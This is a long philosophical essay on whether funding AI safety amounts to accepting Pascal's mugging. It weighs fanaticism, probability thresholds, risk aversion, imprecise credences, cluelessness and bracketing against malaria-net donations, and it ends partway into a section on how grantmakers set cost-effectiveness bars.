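Fanaticism and its alternatives all seem absurd. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a bargain because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%. After about 700 swaps, the ticket will probably fail. After 50,000, the prize is 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting it is less than one in 10^21.

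There are three ways out, and all of them are unattractive:

- **Recklessness** is nearly the same as fanaticism. A reckless person makes every swap and almost certainly dies that night.
- **Timidity** means refusing some swap, however large the prize on offer, because of a tiny fall in probability.
- **Non-transitivity** means holding that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

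Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show what is wrong with timidity. A ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives, except for a 1% chance that it malfunctions and saves 999. That is clearly an improvement. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and reduces the number saved in a malfunction by one. After 1,000 changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves no one. A timid person who prefers the original ticket to this one must therefore reject at least one of the improvements.

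The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson concludes in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) that people should accept fanaticism. Some people avoid fanaticism by holding that each extra good life adds less value as total value approaches an upper limit. The value of a new life then depends on how many good lives there have already been, so a donor choosing between two charities might first need to study how people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson argues that every other way of rejecting fanaticism also makes some choices depend on remote events that the donor can't affect. He adds that many of them also allow people not to prefer a gamble even when they know they would prefer it after learning more.

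He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism must be wrong, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This weakens the intuition but doesn't show that fanaticism is right. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues more directly that anti-fanatical intuitions are untenable in their full generality.

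Accepting fanaticism doesn't clearly strengthen the case for funding AI safety, though. Wilkinson's main example is a choice between saving a child from malaria and giving $2,000 to research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might support infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Even if the research has only a 1 in 10^100 chance of success, its expected value is higher. The research would also have a higher expected value than AI safety, unless AI safety has some chance of an infinite payoff too. A donor who uses astronomical stakes to defend an AI grant therefore needs a reason not to fund research like this instead.

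### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same thing in 1714. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a threshold of one in a million would let Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet, because he thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is smaller than that.

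The main difficulty with the threshold is that the size of a probability depends on how people divide up their choices. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* (2025), an essay that defends a version of the threshold, gives the example of a driver whose risk of death is about 1 in 100 over a lifetime, 1 in a million over a 500-mile journey, and 1 in 500 million over a single mile. A driver with a threshold of 1 in 100 million would wear a seat belt if they considered the whole journey, but not if they decided again at every mile. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry makes the same point with time, since a risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5 billion per minute.

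Outcomes can be divided in the same way. "Ten more happy years" may have a probability of one half, but it covers countless slightly different decades, each very improbable. Someone who ignored very improbable outcomes would therefore assign no value to the ten years.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest, without endorsing it, a repair that ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. The 2025 essay pools similar outcomes and repeated choices before applying the threshold, and lets the weight of a probability fall smoothly to zero. These changes deal with the cases of the driver and the happy years. They also require the donor to decide what counts as similar or repeated, and that decision largely determines whether funding AI safety counts as a bet on a tiny probability.

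### The probability that counts

The usual reply to the mugging charge is that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. In April 2026, Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author on government spending against catastrophes, argued that the relevant probability is instead that the funding makes the difference. He imagined that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance that he can do this is tiny, but he points out that the chance of hell is 50%. That shouldn't persuade anyone, because the chance that handing over the wallet makes the difference is still tiny.

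If the chance of catastrophe is 50% with or without an AI safety grant, that 50% is no reason to make the grant.

A commenter replied that people usually discuss the danger when asking what governments should do. If the risk is high, a government could probably do something about it, so the size of the risk is a fair answer in that case. Thornley agreed, but he had mostly heard the argument from individuals deciding whether to work on AI safety, and it is much more doubtful that one person could do something about the risk.

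His argument also shows that a probability threshold can be applied in two ways. If it applies to how the world might turn out, it doesn't rule out the stranger, because heaven and hell each have a probability of about one half. It rules him out only if it applies to the chance that he changes the result. Anyone who refuses him on these grounds must also judge AI grants by the chance that they change the result.

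Thornley nevertheless thinks that an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough. He says that events are still undecided and that his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is a reason to think the chance isn't astronomically small, but it isn't an estimate. He also accepts that people should count the probability that they cause a catastrophe.

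### How small the probabilities are

Earlier estimates can supply rough numbers. At Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point, a $5,000 gift changes the outcome with probability

**($5,000 / $100 million) × 0.0001 = 5 in a billion**

A career that averts 49 microdooms has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the difference.

| Action | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|
| $5,000 gift, at $100 million per basis point | 1 in 200 million |
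| Junior safety career, on Hassan's original inputs | 1 in 55 million |
| The same career, with the risk corrected to 25% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| $1 billion for AI safety, on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions | 1 in 100,000 |
| Safety career at 49 microdooms | 1 in 20,000 |

These estimates are inconsistent. At $100 million per basis point, a career that averts 49 microdooms is worth $49 million in donations, far more than it costs to employ a researcher. So either the career figure is too high or donors can buy risk reduction much more cheaply.

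Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), compares such numbers with risks that people already take seriously. He suggests one in a million as a very cautious limit, above which nobody should worry about being mugged. His examples are these:

- **Aviation.** A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners can land without one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. Such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights, and one pilot's preparation changes that risk by even less.
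- **Voting.** The chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters. In an election with 20 million voters, it is at most one in two million. Voting can still be worthwhile for someone who cares about everyone the result affects.
- **Asteroids.** The chance of a planet-killing impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers look out for one.

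By this standard, a career at 49 microdooms and the billion-dollar programme are both ordinary long shots. The $5,000 gift is about 200 times below Lewis's limit, but he says only that the worry is misplaced above the limit, not that everything below it is a mugging. He also thinks the limit may be too strict, because people can always divide a sensible precaution into pieces that fall below it.

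The comparisons have two weaknesses. The first is that wearing a seat belt or voting takes very little effort, while fanaticism means giving up a great deal for a tiny chance. Aviation is the better comparison in this respect, since people spend whole careers on it. The second is that the comparisons leave out the quality of the evidence behind each probability. A reader of Lewis's post argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance deserves full weight if it comes from good asteroid statistics, and that a Pascalian probability is one that somebody has more or less made up. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* similarly defends rounding some very small probabilities down to zero because of the state of the evidence.

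The AI figures are much closer to made-up numbers than to asteroid statistics. Lewis replied that donors should reduce a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then take the result at face value. This approach is better than a fixed threshold because it lets a donor treat two equally small probabilities differently when the evidence for one is much stronger.

The number of lives at stake also limits how small a probability could justify a donation. For someone who counts only the 8 billion people now alive, a $5,000 gift does more good than saving one life with malaria nets only if its chance of preventing extinction is above 1 in 8 billion. For someone who counts 10^24 future lives, the limit is 1 in 10^24. The 2025 essay rejects funding an imaginary researcher with a 1 in 10^20 chance of success, even though the longtermist calculation, unlike the one limited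 to people now alive, gives the grant an enormous expected value.

### One gift or the whole field

Suppose 200,000 people each give $5,000, for a total of $1 billion. At the same price, that removes ten basis points of risk, which is a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction. If each person applied a one-in-a-million threshold to their own gift, as the driver did to each mile, nobody would give and the whole benefit would be lost.

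The 2025 essay therefore evaluates a small donation as part of the collective effort. One reader objected that drivers have a reason to consider their own journeys together, because they can reuse today's excuse tomorrow. A donor has much less influence over other donors than a driver has over their own future journeys. Someone who uses a threshold therefore needs to explain why strangers' gifts should count together with their own. Someone who maximises expected value doesn't need to, because by their calculation the gift saves 40 present lives in expectation however the gifts are grouped.

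Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy over a long series of gambles, because luck evens out, but that people live only once and make too few decisions for that to happen. Wilkinson answers that many people's decisions shape the world, so their luck can even out even if one person's doesn't. His answer works better for 200,000 unrelated gambles than for 200,000 gifts to AI safety, whose results all depend on whether humanity survives. If the gifts together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them does.

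Yudkowsky also considers the whole effort's chance of success. He says he regrets inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", because people now apply it to any charity with high stakes, whether or not its chance of success is low. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, he argues, each extra dollar changes the probability of success only slightly, and this doesn't make the case for funding it a mugging. It would be a mugging if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to end the discussion. He rejects that kind of argument for work on existential risk, because he expects better opportunities to be available.

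This answers critics who look only at the single dollar. But it also means the label could fit if the whole field is nearly hopeless, and some readers have turned the point against Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about survival. One of them would object if the chance that anyone solves the problem were roughly 1 in 1,000, but not if it were above 1%. Thornley's question about the difference a person makes also remains open, because a donor can't infer from the field's chance of success whether the next gift would raise it.

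### What risk aversion changes

A donor can dislike long shots without ignoring them. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a chance p of a benefit gets the weight r(p), where the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. Suppose a cautious donor uses r(p) = p². The $5,000 gift then counts as (5 × 10^-9)² × 8 billion, or 0.0000002 lives instead of 40, which is far less than the same gift would count for if spent on malaria nets.

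That calculation applies the function to the difference the gift makes, but the donor could instead apply it to how the world turns out. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the gift raises the weight on survival from 0.9² to (0.9 + 5 × 10^-9)², which is worth 72 lives. The same attitude to risk therefore makes the gift almost worthless to a donor who fears wasting money, but more valuable than before to one who fears extinction.

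Rethink Priorities found a similar split in 2023, when it compared malaria nets with 12 invented projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. Three of the projects show what mattered most:

| Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Value without risk aversion | Value with slight aversion to failure and harm |
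|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10 times the nets | Still positive |
| 90% | 55% | 10 times the nets | Worse than doing nothing |
| 20% | 55% | 42 times the nets | Worse than doing nothing |

The projects in the top two rows have almost the same expected value, but only the one that is unlikely to backfire has positive value for a slightly risk-averse donor. The project in the bottom row looks best to a risk-neutral donor but worse than nothing to a slightly risk-averse one. The middle project keeps its positive value if the donor is averse to raising the probability of catastrophe rather than to failing to prevent an actual one. Donors who most want to avoid the worst states of the world should value existential risk work more highly relative to the alternatives.

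These results are optimistic about existential risk projects, because even the least promising one has a 20% chance of changing the risk, compared with 2.7% for the large AI project in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause tool.

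## Imprecise credences: using a range of probabilities instead of one

Even a risk-averse donor needs a probability for each outcome, including the grant backfiring. For many AI safety grants, several probabilities seem equally reasonable, and some of them make the grant look harmful. Some philosophers think a donor in this position should use the whole range instead of picking one probability from it.

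A credence is a degree of belief, such as being 70% confident that it will rain. An imprecise credence represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact probability to every claim the person has considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled view where they disagree.

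People often describe such a set by its lowest and highest probabilities, say 10% to 80%, but this omits how options compare under each probability function in the set. Suppose two AI safety grants would have exactly the same effect on extinction risk, whatever that effect is, and one of them would also save ten people from malaria. The two grants' ranges of expected value overlap almost completely, yet the grant that also saves the ten people has the higher expected value under every probability function in the set.

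A donor with an imprecise credence has several probability distributions over a grant's effects, each with its own expected value, and no weights for combining them. This differs from having one wide distribution. A donor who thinks a grant is equally likely to have any effect between very bad and very good is extremely uncertain, but can still average the possibilities to get one expected value. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) argues against adding weights to combine the distributions, because anyone who finds exact probabilities arbitrary should find exact weights on those probabilities arbitrary too.

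Having an imprecise credence is also different from not having thought about the question yet. A donor who hasn't read the grant application may be able to form an opinion in an afternoon. The philosopher Isaac Levi had in mind people who have studied the evidence and reached "a very clear and cool judgment" that it doesn't justify any particular number.

### Joyce's argument from thin evidence

The philosopher James Joyce defended imprecise credences in 2005 by separating the weight of evidence (how much there is) from its balance (which way it points). If one coin is known to be fair and another's bias is completely unknown, a person who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 50% for both, even though they know far more about the first coin. With imprecise credences, they can give 50% for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the second. Joyce thought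 this was the right response because the evidence about the second coin doesn't rule out any value in that range.

Symmetry gives some reason to assign the mysterious coin 50%. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes a case with no symmetry, although he goes on to reject Joyce's conclusion. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody could say whether the next object has an 18%, 54% or 91% chance of being toothpaste. GiveWell's malaria calculations use death rates, which are more like the familiar coin, but the effect of an AI safety grant on extinction is more like the stranger's bag.

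Many people also bet as if they had imprecise credences. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a person who prefers the bet with the highest minimum chance of winning would make both. Red has a one-third chance, while blue could have none. "Not red" has a two-thirds chance, while "not blue" could have as little as one third. This rule can explain the choices, but people may not be following it. They may simply suspect that whoever is offering the bet knows what is in the urn.

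### One grant under several rules

Suppose a donor is again choosing between a $10 million AI safety grant and malaria nets that would save 2,000 people. On the most favourable probability function in the donor's set, the grant lowers the risk of extinction by 5 in a million. On the least favourable, it raises the risk by 2 in a million, perhaps because the research speeds up AI development. With 8 billion people alive, the expected effect ranges from 40,000 lives saved to 16,000 lives lost. The favourable end implies a price of $200 million per basis point of risk reduction, which Zhang would have paid for an urgent project, so it isn't extravagant.

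The grant beats the nets on every function that gives a reduction of more than 0.25 in a million, and loses on the others. The donor therefore needs a rule for choosing when the committee disagrees:

| Rule | How the donor judges the grant | Value in lives | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Rejects it only if another option is at least as good on every function and better on some | −16,000 to 40,000 | Either |
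| Worst case | By the least favourable function | −16,000 | Nets |
| Weighted, 25% on the best case | By a mix of best and worst | −2,000 | Nets |
| Weighted, 40% on the best case | By a mix of best and worst | 6,400 | Grant |
| Midpoint | Halfway between best and worst | 12,000 | Grant |

If w is the weight on the best case, a donor who uses the weighted rule chooses the grant when

**w × 40,000 − (1 − w) × 16,000 > 2,000**

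which means when w is above about 32%. No fact about AI determines w. It measures how far the donor is willing to hope for the best, and two donors who agree on all the evidence can choose differently because of it.

Maximality differs from indifference in how small changes affect the choice, though the two can look alike. An indifferent donor would switch to nets as soon as they became slightly cheaper. A donor who follows maximality could still choose either option if the price of saving a life with nets fell from $5,000 to $1,250. This donor would have to buy nets only if the price fell below $250, when they would save more than 40,000 people.

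A large enough future can determine whether a donor with a single probability should make the grant. With the imprecise credence, a future of 10^14 people widens the range of expected outcomes to between 200 million lives lost and 500 million saved. Maximality still permits either choice, and a donor who judges by the worst case has even more reason to avoid the grant. The weight a donor must give the best case to favor the grant falls from 32% to about 29% and stays there, however many more people the donor counts.

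The outcome would be different if the grant had a positive expected benefit under every function in the set. If the range were 0.1 to 5 in a million, the grant would save between 800 and 40,000 lives, counting only people alive now, and it would still be unclear whether it was better than nets. Counting 10^14 future lives, it would save at least 10 million and be better than nets under every rule in the table. A large enough number of future lives can therefore make up for doubt about the size of an effect, but not for doubt about whether the effect is good or bad.

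### Cluelessness, for malaria nets as well as AI

Cluelessness means being unable to say whether an act's overall long-run effects are better or worse than an alternative's. Hilary Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling one. As an example of the harmless kind, helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive children and so who is born for centuries afterwards. There is no reason to expect those changes to be good rather than bad, and Greaves thinks people can ignore them. In the troubling kind, which she calls complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and others to expect bad ones, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

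AI safety research fits this description, since it may prevent a disaster, but it may also help companies build dangerous systems sooner. Malaria nets fit it too, because the children they save make the population larger. That might speed up economic growth and technology, but it could also use up resources or make politics less stable.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) compares nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Nets look far better if only the immediate effects count. Mogensen argues that beliefs about the remote effects should be so imprecise that a donor who counts everything can't rank the two charities. Kollin and colleagues put invented numbers on the case:

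1. Nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it.
2. Future people lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't.
3. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for a wish, and between 30% and 80% if the donor pays for nets.
4. The wish then has an expected value of 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = **6**.
5. The nets have an expected value of between 10 + 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 100 = **−60** and 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = **15**.

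Since 6 lies inside that range, maximality permits either donation, even though nets do ten times as much for the children directly involved.

The grant example's figure of 2,000 lives for the nets was therefore too simple for a donor who counts future people. Suppose $10 million of nets could raise or lower extinction risk by one in 100 million through their effects on population and growth. That would add or subtract only 80 lives among people alive now, which is small next to 2,000, but a million lives in a future of 10^14 people. A worst-case donor would then prefer nets to the AI grant but, if keeping the money has no effect on the risk, would rather keep it than fund either.

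A donor who counts only people alive now can still be fairly confident that nets help, and can't say the same of the grant.

### Considerations nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the trouble comes mainly from what he calls unawareness. Donors haven't thought of many of the ways the future could go, and they picture the rest too vaguely to value them. "A misaligned AI takes over" might mean that the AI destroys everything people value, or that it leaves humanity a share of the galaxy. DiGiovanni's *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) proposes valuing an action under every plausible way of filling in the details and preferring it to another only if it does better under all of them.

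He works through an example about AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if their aims are bad. The future belongs to a rogue AI, to benevolent humans, to malevolent humans, or to none of these. He assigns each future a range of values on an arbitrary scale, and a range for how much the research changes its probability. Then he varies the inputs within those ranges:

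| What changes | Effect of the research before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The value of benevolent human control falls from 2 to 0.2, with rogue AI control at 0.7 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research raises the chance of rogue AI by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by as much, at the expense of other futures | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Most of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to worse, unspecified futures instead of benevolent humans | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

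The arithmetic is correct, and DiGiovanni says openly that he made up the inputs, because he argues that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But the three reversals don't matter equally to every donor. The reversal in the top row requires the donor to think that a galaxy run by a rogue AI might be better than one run by well-meaning people. Someone who gives equal weight to all minds anywhere in the universe could think so, but this reversal is irrelevant to a donor who wants to stop an AI from killing the people now alive. That donor still has to worry about the reversal in the middle row, because research that makes a takeover more likely is bad on almost any view.

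Greaves and MacAskill think the range should be narrower. They don't think any reasonable set of probability functions includes an estimate even as low as the sceptic's 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, the range is entirely positive and a large future settles the choice. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate the chance of backfire. The disagreement is largely about how much to infer from past surprises, such as the discovery that a safety technique can make AI products easier to sell. A few such discoveries are good evidence that more are coming, but they don't show that the remaining surprises are large enough to outweigh the benefit.

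The unknown effects might cancel out, as MacAskill has said of the harmless kind of cluelessness, in which an act changes who is born. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies that not knowing whether the net effect is good or bad doesn't make the good and bad effects exactly equal, and that each new discovery should change what people expect of the effects still unknown. A reader answered that a donor who learns something about the direction of the error should correct the estimate and act on it. DiGiovanni responded that the discoveries point in several directions, with no clear way to add them up.

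He concludes that a person who aims only at the best total consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times, has no justification for preferring any action to any other. He still thinks people have reasons to be honest and compassionate, and a donor can act on those.

### Proposals for acting anyway

Kollin and colleagues try to defend the common-sense idea that donors should go by the effects they can judge. They call this bracketing and describe two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, a donor sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on everybody else. In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom the total effect is clear, and chooses the option that is better for those groups.

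In the Make-A-Wish case, a donor using either version sets aside the future people and favours nets by 10 to 1. Such a donor also favours nets over the AI grant. The grant might slightly raise or slightly lower any living person's chance of dying, so a bottom-up donor sets aside everyone except the children who would sleep under the nets. The nets help those children far more than the grant could help or harm them. A top-down donor can consider any group of up to 400 million people that includes those children, because even on the best case for the grant, it would save fewer than 2,000 people in the group.

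The versions give different results when effects on individuals are unclear but the total is not. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. One plan gives Ann 10 if it lands heads and Ben 10 if it lands tails. The other gives Ann and Ben 4 each whatever happens, and gives Cat 1. It is unclear which plan is better for Ann or for Ben, so a bottom-up donor ignores the effects on them and chooses the plan that helps Cat. But that plan is worth 9 in total, while the first is worth 10 however the coin lands. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because it avoids this result.

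Both versions can also rank options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A person with such preferences might pay for a series of swaps and end up where they started. Kollin and colleagues propose a version for sequences of choices that prevents this. They argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over shaping the far future. Bracketing could still favour AI safety, however. If the grant clearly lowered the risk by at least 1 in a million, it would save at least 8,000 people alive today, and a bracketing donor would choose it over nets.

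The Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition on the problem in August 2026, which drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Thornley won with an argument that maximality permits too much. In a simple version, a coin has an unknown bias, and someone can bet on heads, bet on tails, or take $4 for certain. A correct bet pays $10. Neither bet beats the $4 on every probability function, so maximality permits taking the $4. But tossing a fair coin to choose the bet gives an expected $5 whatever the bias is, so taking the $4 is a mistake. Thornley concludes that donors should rule out options that aren't best on any function. This could remove many projects from a long list, but it doesn't help with the choice between the grant and the nets, because each is best on some functions.

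Magnus Vinding, who tied for second place, objected that under maximality a single function that ranks the options differently can turn a clear preference into no preference. He suggested measuring how strongly the functions support an option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the AI grant, that is (12,000 − 2,000) / 28,000, or about 0.36, where 1 would mean that the ranges no longer overlap. With 10^14 future lives, it rises only to 0.43. By this measure, the donor would have only a weak reason to choose the grant, however large the future was.

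Another entry, which also tied for second place, defended bottom-up bracketing by arguing that reasons to do good come from individual people, not from totals. DiGiovanni, one of the judges, liked the method but doubted it would guide anyone, because nets help some people in the far future and harm others. The other judges were Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, Kollin's co-author. The three judges reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they didn't award the top prize of up to $50,000. All had written in defence of cluelessness, so their verdict is weak evidence that the replies fail.

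### Two bets and a sure profit

Elga's objection is about betting, and he thinks it shows that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. He offers two bets on some claim, such as rain tomorrow, one straight after the other:

- **Bet A** loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. But suppose someone's credence in rain runs from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A is then between −$5 and $12.50, and that of bet B is between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality permits refusing each bet individually, so this person may refuse both and miss out on a guaranteed $5. Someone who judges each bet separately by its worst case will refuse both, and so will anyone who uses the weighted rule and gives the best case a weight below about 29%.

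The midpoint rule avoids the mistake, because at 45% both bets look good. Elga replies that the rule defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket that wins $100 if it rains.

Elga also considers requiring people to plan ahead, so that anyone who refuses bet A must accept bet B. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same possible payoffs, and she has the same beliefs about rain, whether or not somebody offered her bet A earlier. Elga concludes that refusing bet B can't be irrational for her in one case and rational in the other.

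According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers have since described a rule for imprecise credences that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction to his paper. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele point out that the rule gives strange results in other cases, and they defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets. In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss (2014) argues that choices spread over time support imprecise credences, once we notice how complicated our intuitions about rational choice are.

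Suppose one grant helps if AI progress is fast and does harm if it is slow, another does the reverse, and funding both is certain to do some good. A foundation committee that reviews the proposals in different months might reject both. It can easily avoid this by reviewing them together, but that doesn't help it decide on a single grant that has no offsetting partner.

### Evidence that widens the range

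Roger White's 2010 objection concerns learning. He imagines that you know nothing about a claim X. Someone who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin, writes the true statement ("X" or "not X") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin then lands with "X" showing. You now know that it landed heads if and only if X is true, so your credence in heads must match your credence in X, which ranges from 0 to 100%.

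Seeing "not X" would have widened the range in the same way, an effect philosophers call dilation. So you know before looking that you will end up with no idea whether the coin landed heads. White thinks that if you know what your opinion will be once you have more evidence, you should hold it already.

Defenders reply that each member of the committee reasons correctly. A member who is 90% sure of X should become 90% sure of heads on seeing "X", and 10% sure on seeing "not X". The ranges are the same in both cases, but the opinions behind them differ. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that something similar happens in a much broader class of theories, so it isn't a special defect of imprecise credences.

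Even if dilation is rational, it weakens the usually safe advice that donors should pay for more evidence when a decision is unclear. Free information never makes a choice worse in expectation for a donor who uses a single probability, but a new study could leave a donor who uses a range less able to choose than before. For example, a test might show that a safety technique changes how AI models behave, but not whether the change makes disaster more or less likely.

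### Where the range should end

Using a range means choosing two arbitrary numbers instead of one. If nobody can justify saying that the grant lowers the risk by exactly 1.5 in a million, nobody can justify limits of −2 and +5 in a million either. DiGiovanni accepts this and describes his model as the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind. He asks why anyone would respond to arbitrary limits by choosing a single number, which is even more arbitrary.

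How good that answer is depends on the rule. Under maximality, both choices remain permissible whether the worst case is −2 or −3, and the exact limit matters only near the point where the grant and the nets have equal value. The limit matters more under the weighted rule. With a worst case of −2, the best case needs a weight of 32%, compared with 41% at −3 and 21% at −1.

A donor who uses the widest possible range, 0–100%, avoids the charge of arbitrariness but can never learn from evidence. Suppose a study's result is ten times as likely if a technique works as if it doesn't. That result would move a credence of 10–80% that the technique works to about 53–98%, but it would leave a credence of 0–100% unchanged, because no evidence can change a probability of 0% or 100%. A useful range therefore has to exclude some probabilities, and the donor needs judgement to decide which.

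Jim Buhler (2026), writing about unawareness in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, similarly doubts that there is a clear line between problems a person understands well enough to trust a best guess and problems where they must suspend judgement. DiGiovanni's test is whether the answer depends on arbitrary choices about details. Under that test, people can clearly trust their judgement about everyday matters, but different people will draw the line in different places for an AI grant whose effects they count over only the next 20 years.

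### Does the range leave a donor paralysed?

If the theory permits either choice, it seems to have failed to help the donor decide. Jon Williamson argued that this kind of paralysis counts against imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the theory is meant to allow it, because sometimes the evidence really doesn't favour either option.

A donor still has to choose a recipient. Soares compares this to being forced at gunpoint to bet on a time, and argues that you should pick an exact minute as well as you can, however uncomfortable it feels. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't create a reason for either option. A donor can pick the grant because of a promise, or the nets out of concern for children who are sick today, without claiming that the choice has the best consequences overall.

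This is a fair reply, but a foundation that funds the grant on these terms can't tell a malaria charity that the charity's work does less good. It can say only that nobody has shown the grant to be worse.

### One number, and how far it would move

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving a precise best guess along with its resilience, rather than a number or a range alone. Resilience is how much the guess would be likely to change with more thought or evidence. Someone might say "0.37, but another hour's thought could double or halve it". Rounding this to "fairly unlikely" avoids false precision but loses information.

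Resilience also captures much of the difference between Joyce's two coins. If someone initially treats every possible bias of the mysterious coin as equally likely, seeing it land heads once raises their credence in heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. Seeing the familiar coin land heads once hardly changes their credence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this difference in resilience doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, because both bets have the same expected value.

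For the AI grant, a donor following Lewis might say "a reduction of 1.5 in a million, but good research could move that to anywhere between −2 and +5". At the best guess, the grant saves 12,000 lives, so it beats the nets. But the wide range suggests a better plan, which is to pay for research first. Suppose a study could reveal the true figure, and the donor thinks −2 and +5 are equally likely. The donor would then fund the grant if the figure were +5 and buy nets if it were −2, saving an average of (40,000 + 2,000) / 2 = 21,000 lives. If smaller budgets achieve proportionally less, it would be worth spending up to 43% of the $10 million on the study. No real study could settle the question so completely, but even a much weaker one could be worth its price.

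Lewis also thinks people make better decisions in practice when they commit to a number. He points to forecasters who do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and argues that similar judgement should give donors at least slightly useful guesses about which actions are better. DiGiovanni objects that any test of "better decisions" assumes a precise way of averaging over problems, and that success at forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to the far future. This second objection is much stronger for effects over millions of years than for the next few decades, where forecasters can check some of their answers.

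The two approaches often agree. If every plausible figure for the grant is above 0.25 in a million, the grant beats the nets for people alive now, whether the donor uses a range or a best guess. If every figure is below that, the nets do better. A donor therefore needs to choose between Lewis and DiGiovanni only if the plausible range includes the break-even point.

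## How grantmakers use the estimates

A large foundation makes hundreds of grants and can fund several causes at once. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of AI safety, calculates a return for many of its health grants, but its guides to its methods contain no estimate of how much an AI grant reduces existential risk. For AI it relies mainly on the judgement of specialist staff, and it divides its money between causes without ranking them all on one scale.

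### The bar for health grants

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and counts a year of healthy life as 100,000 units. A grant should normally produce at least 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50. A grant can meet this bar with a near-certain return of 3,000 units per dollar or a 10% chance of 30,000.

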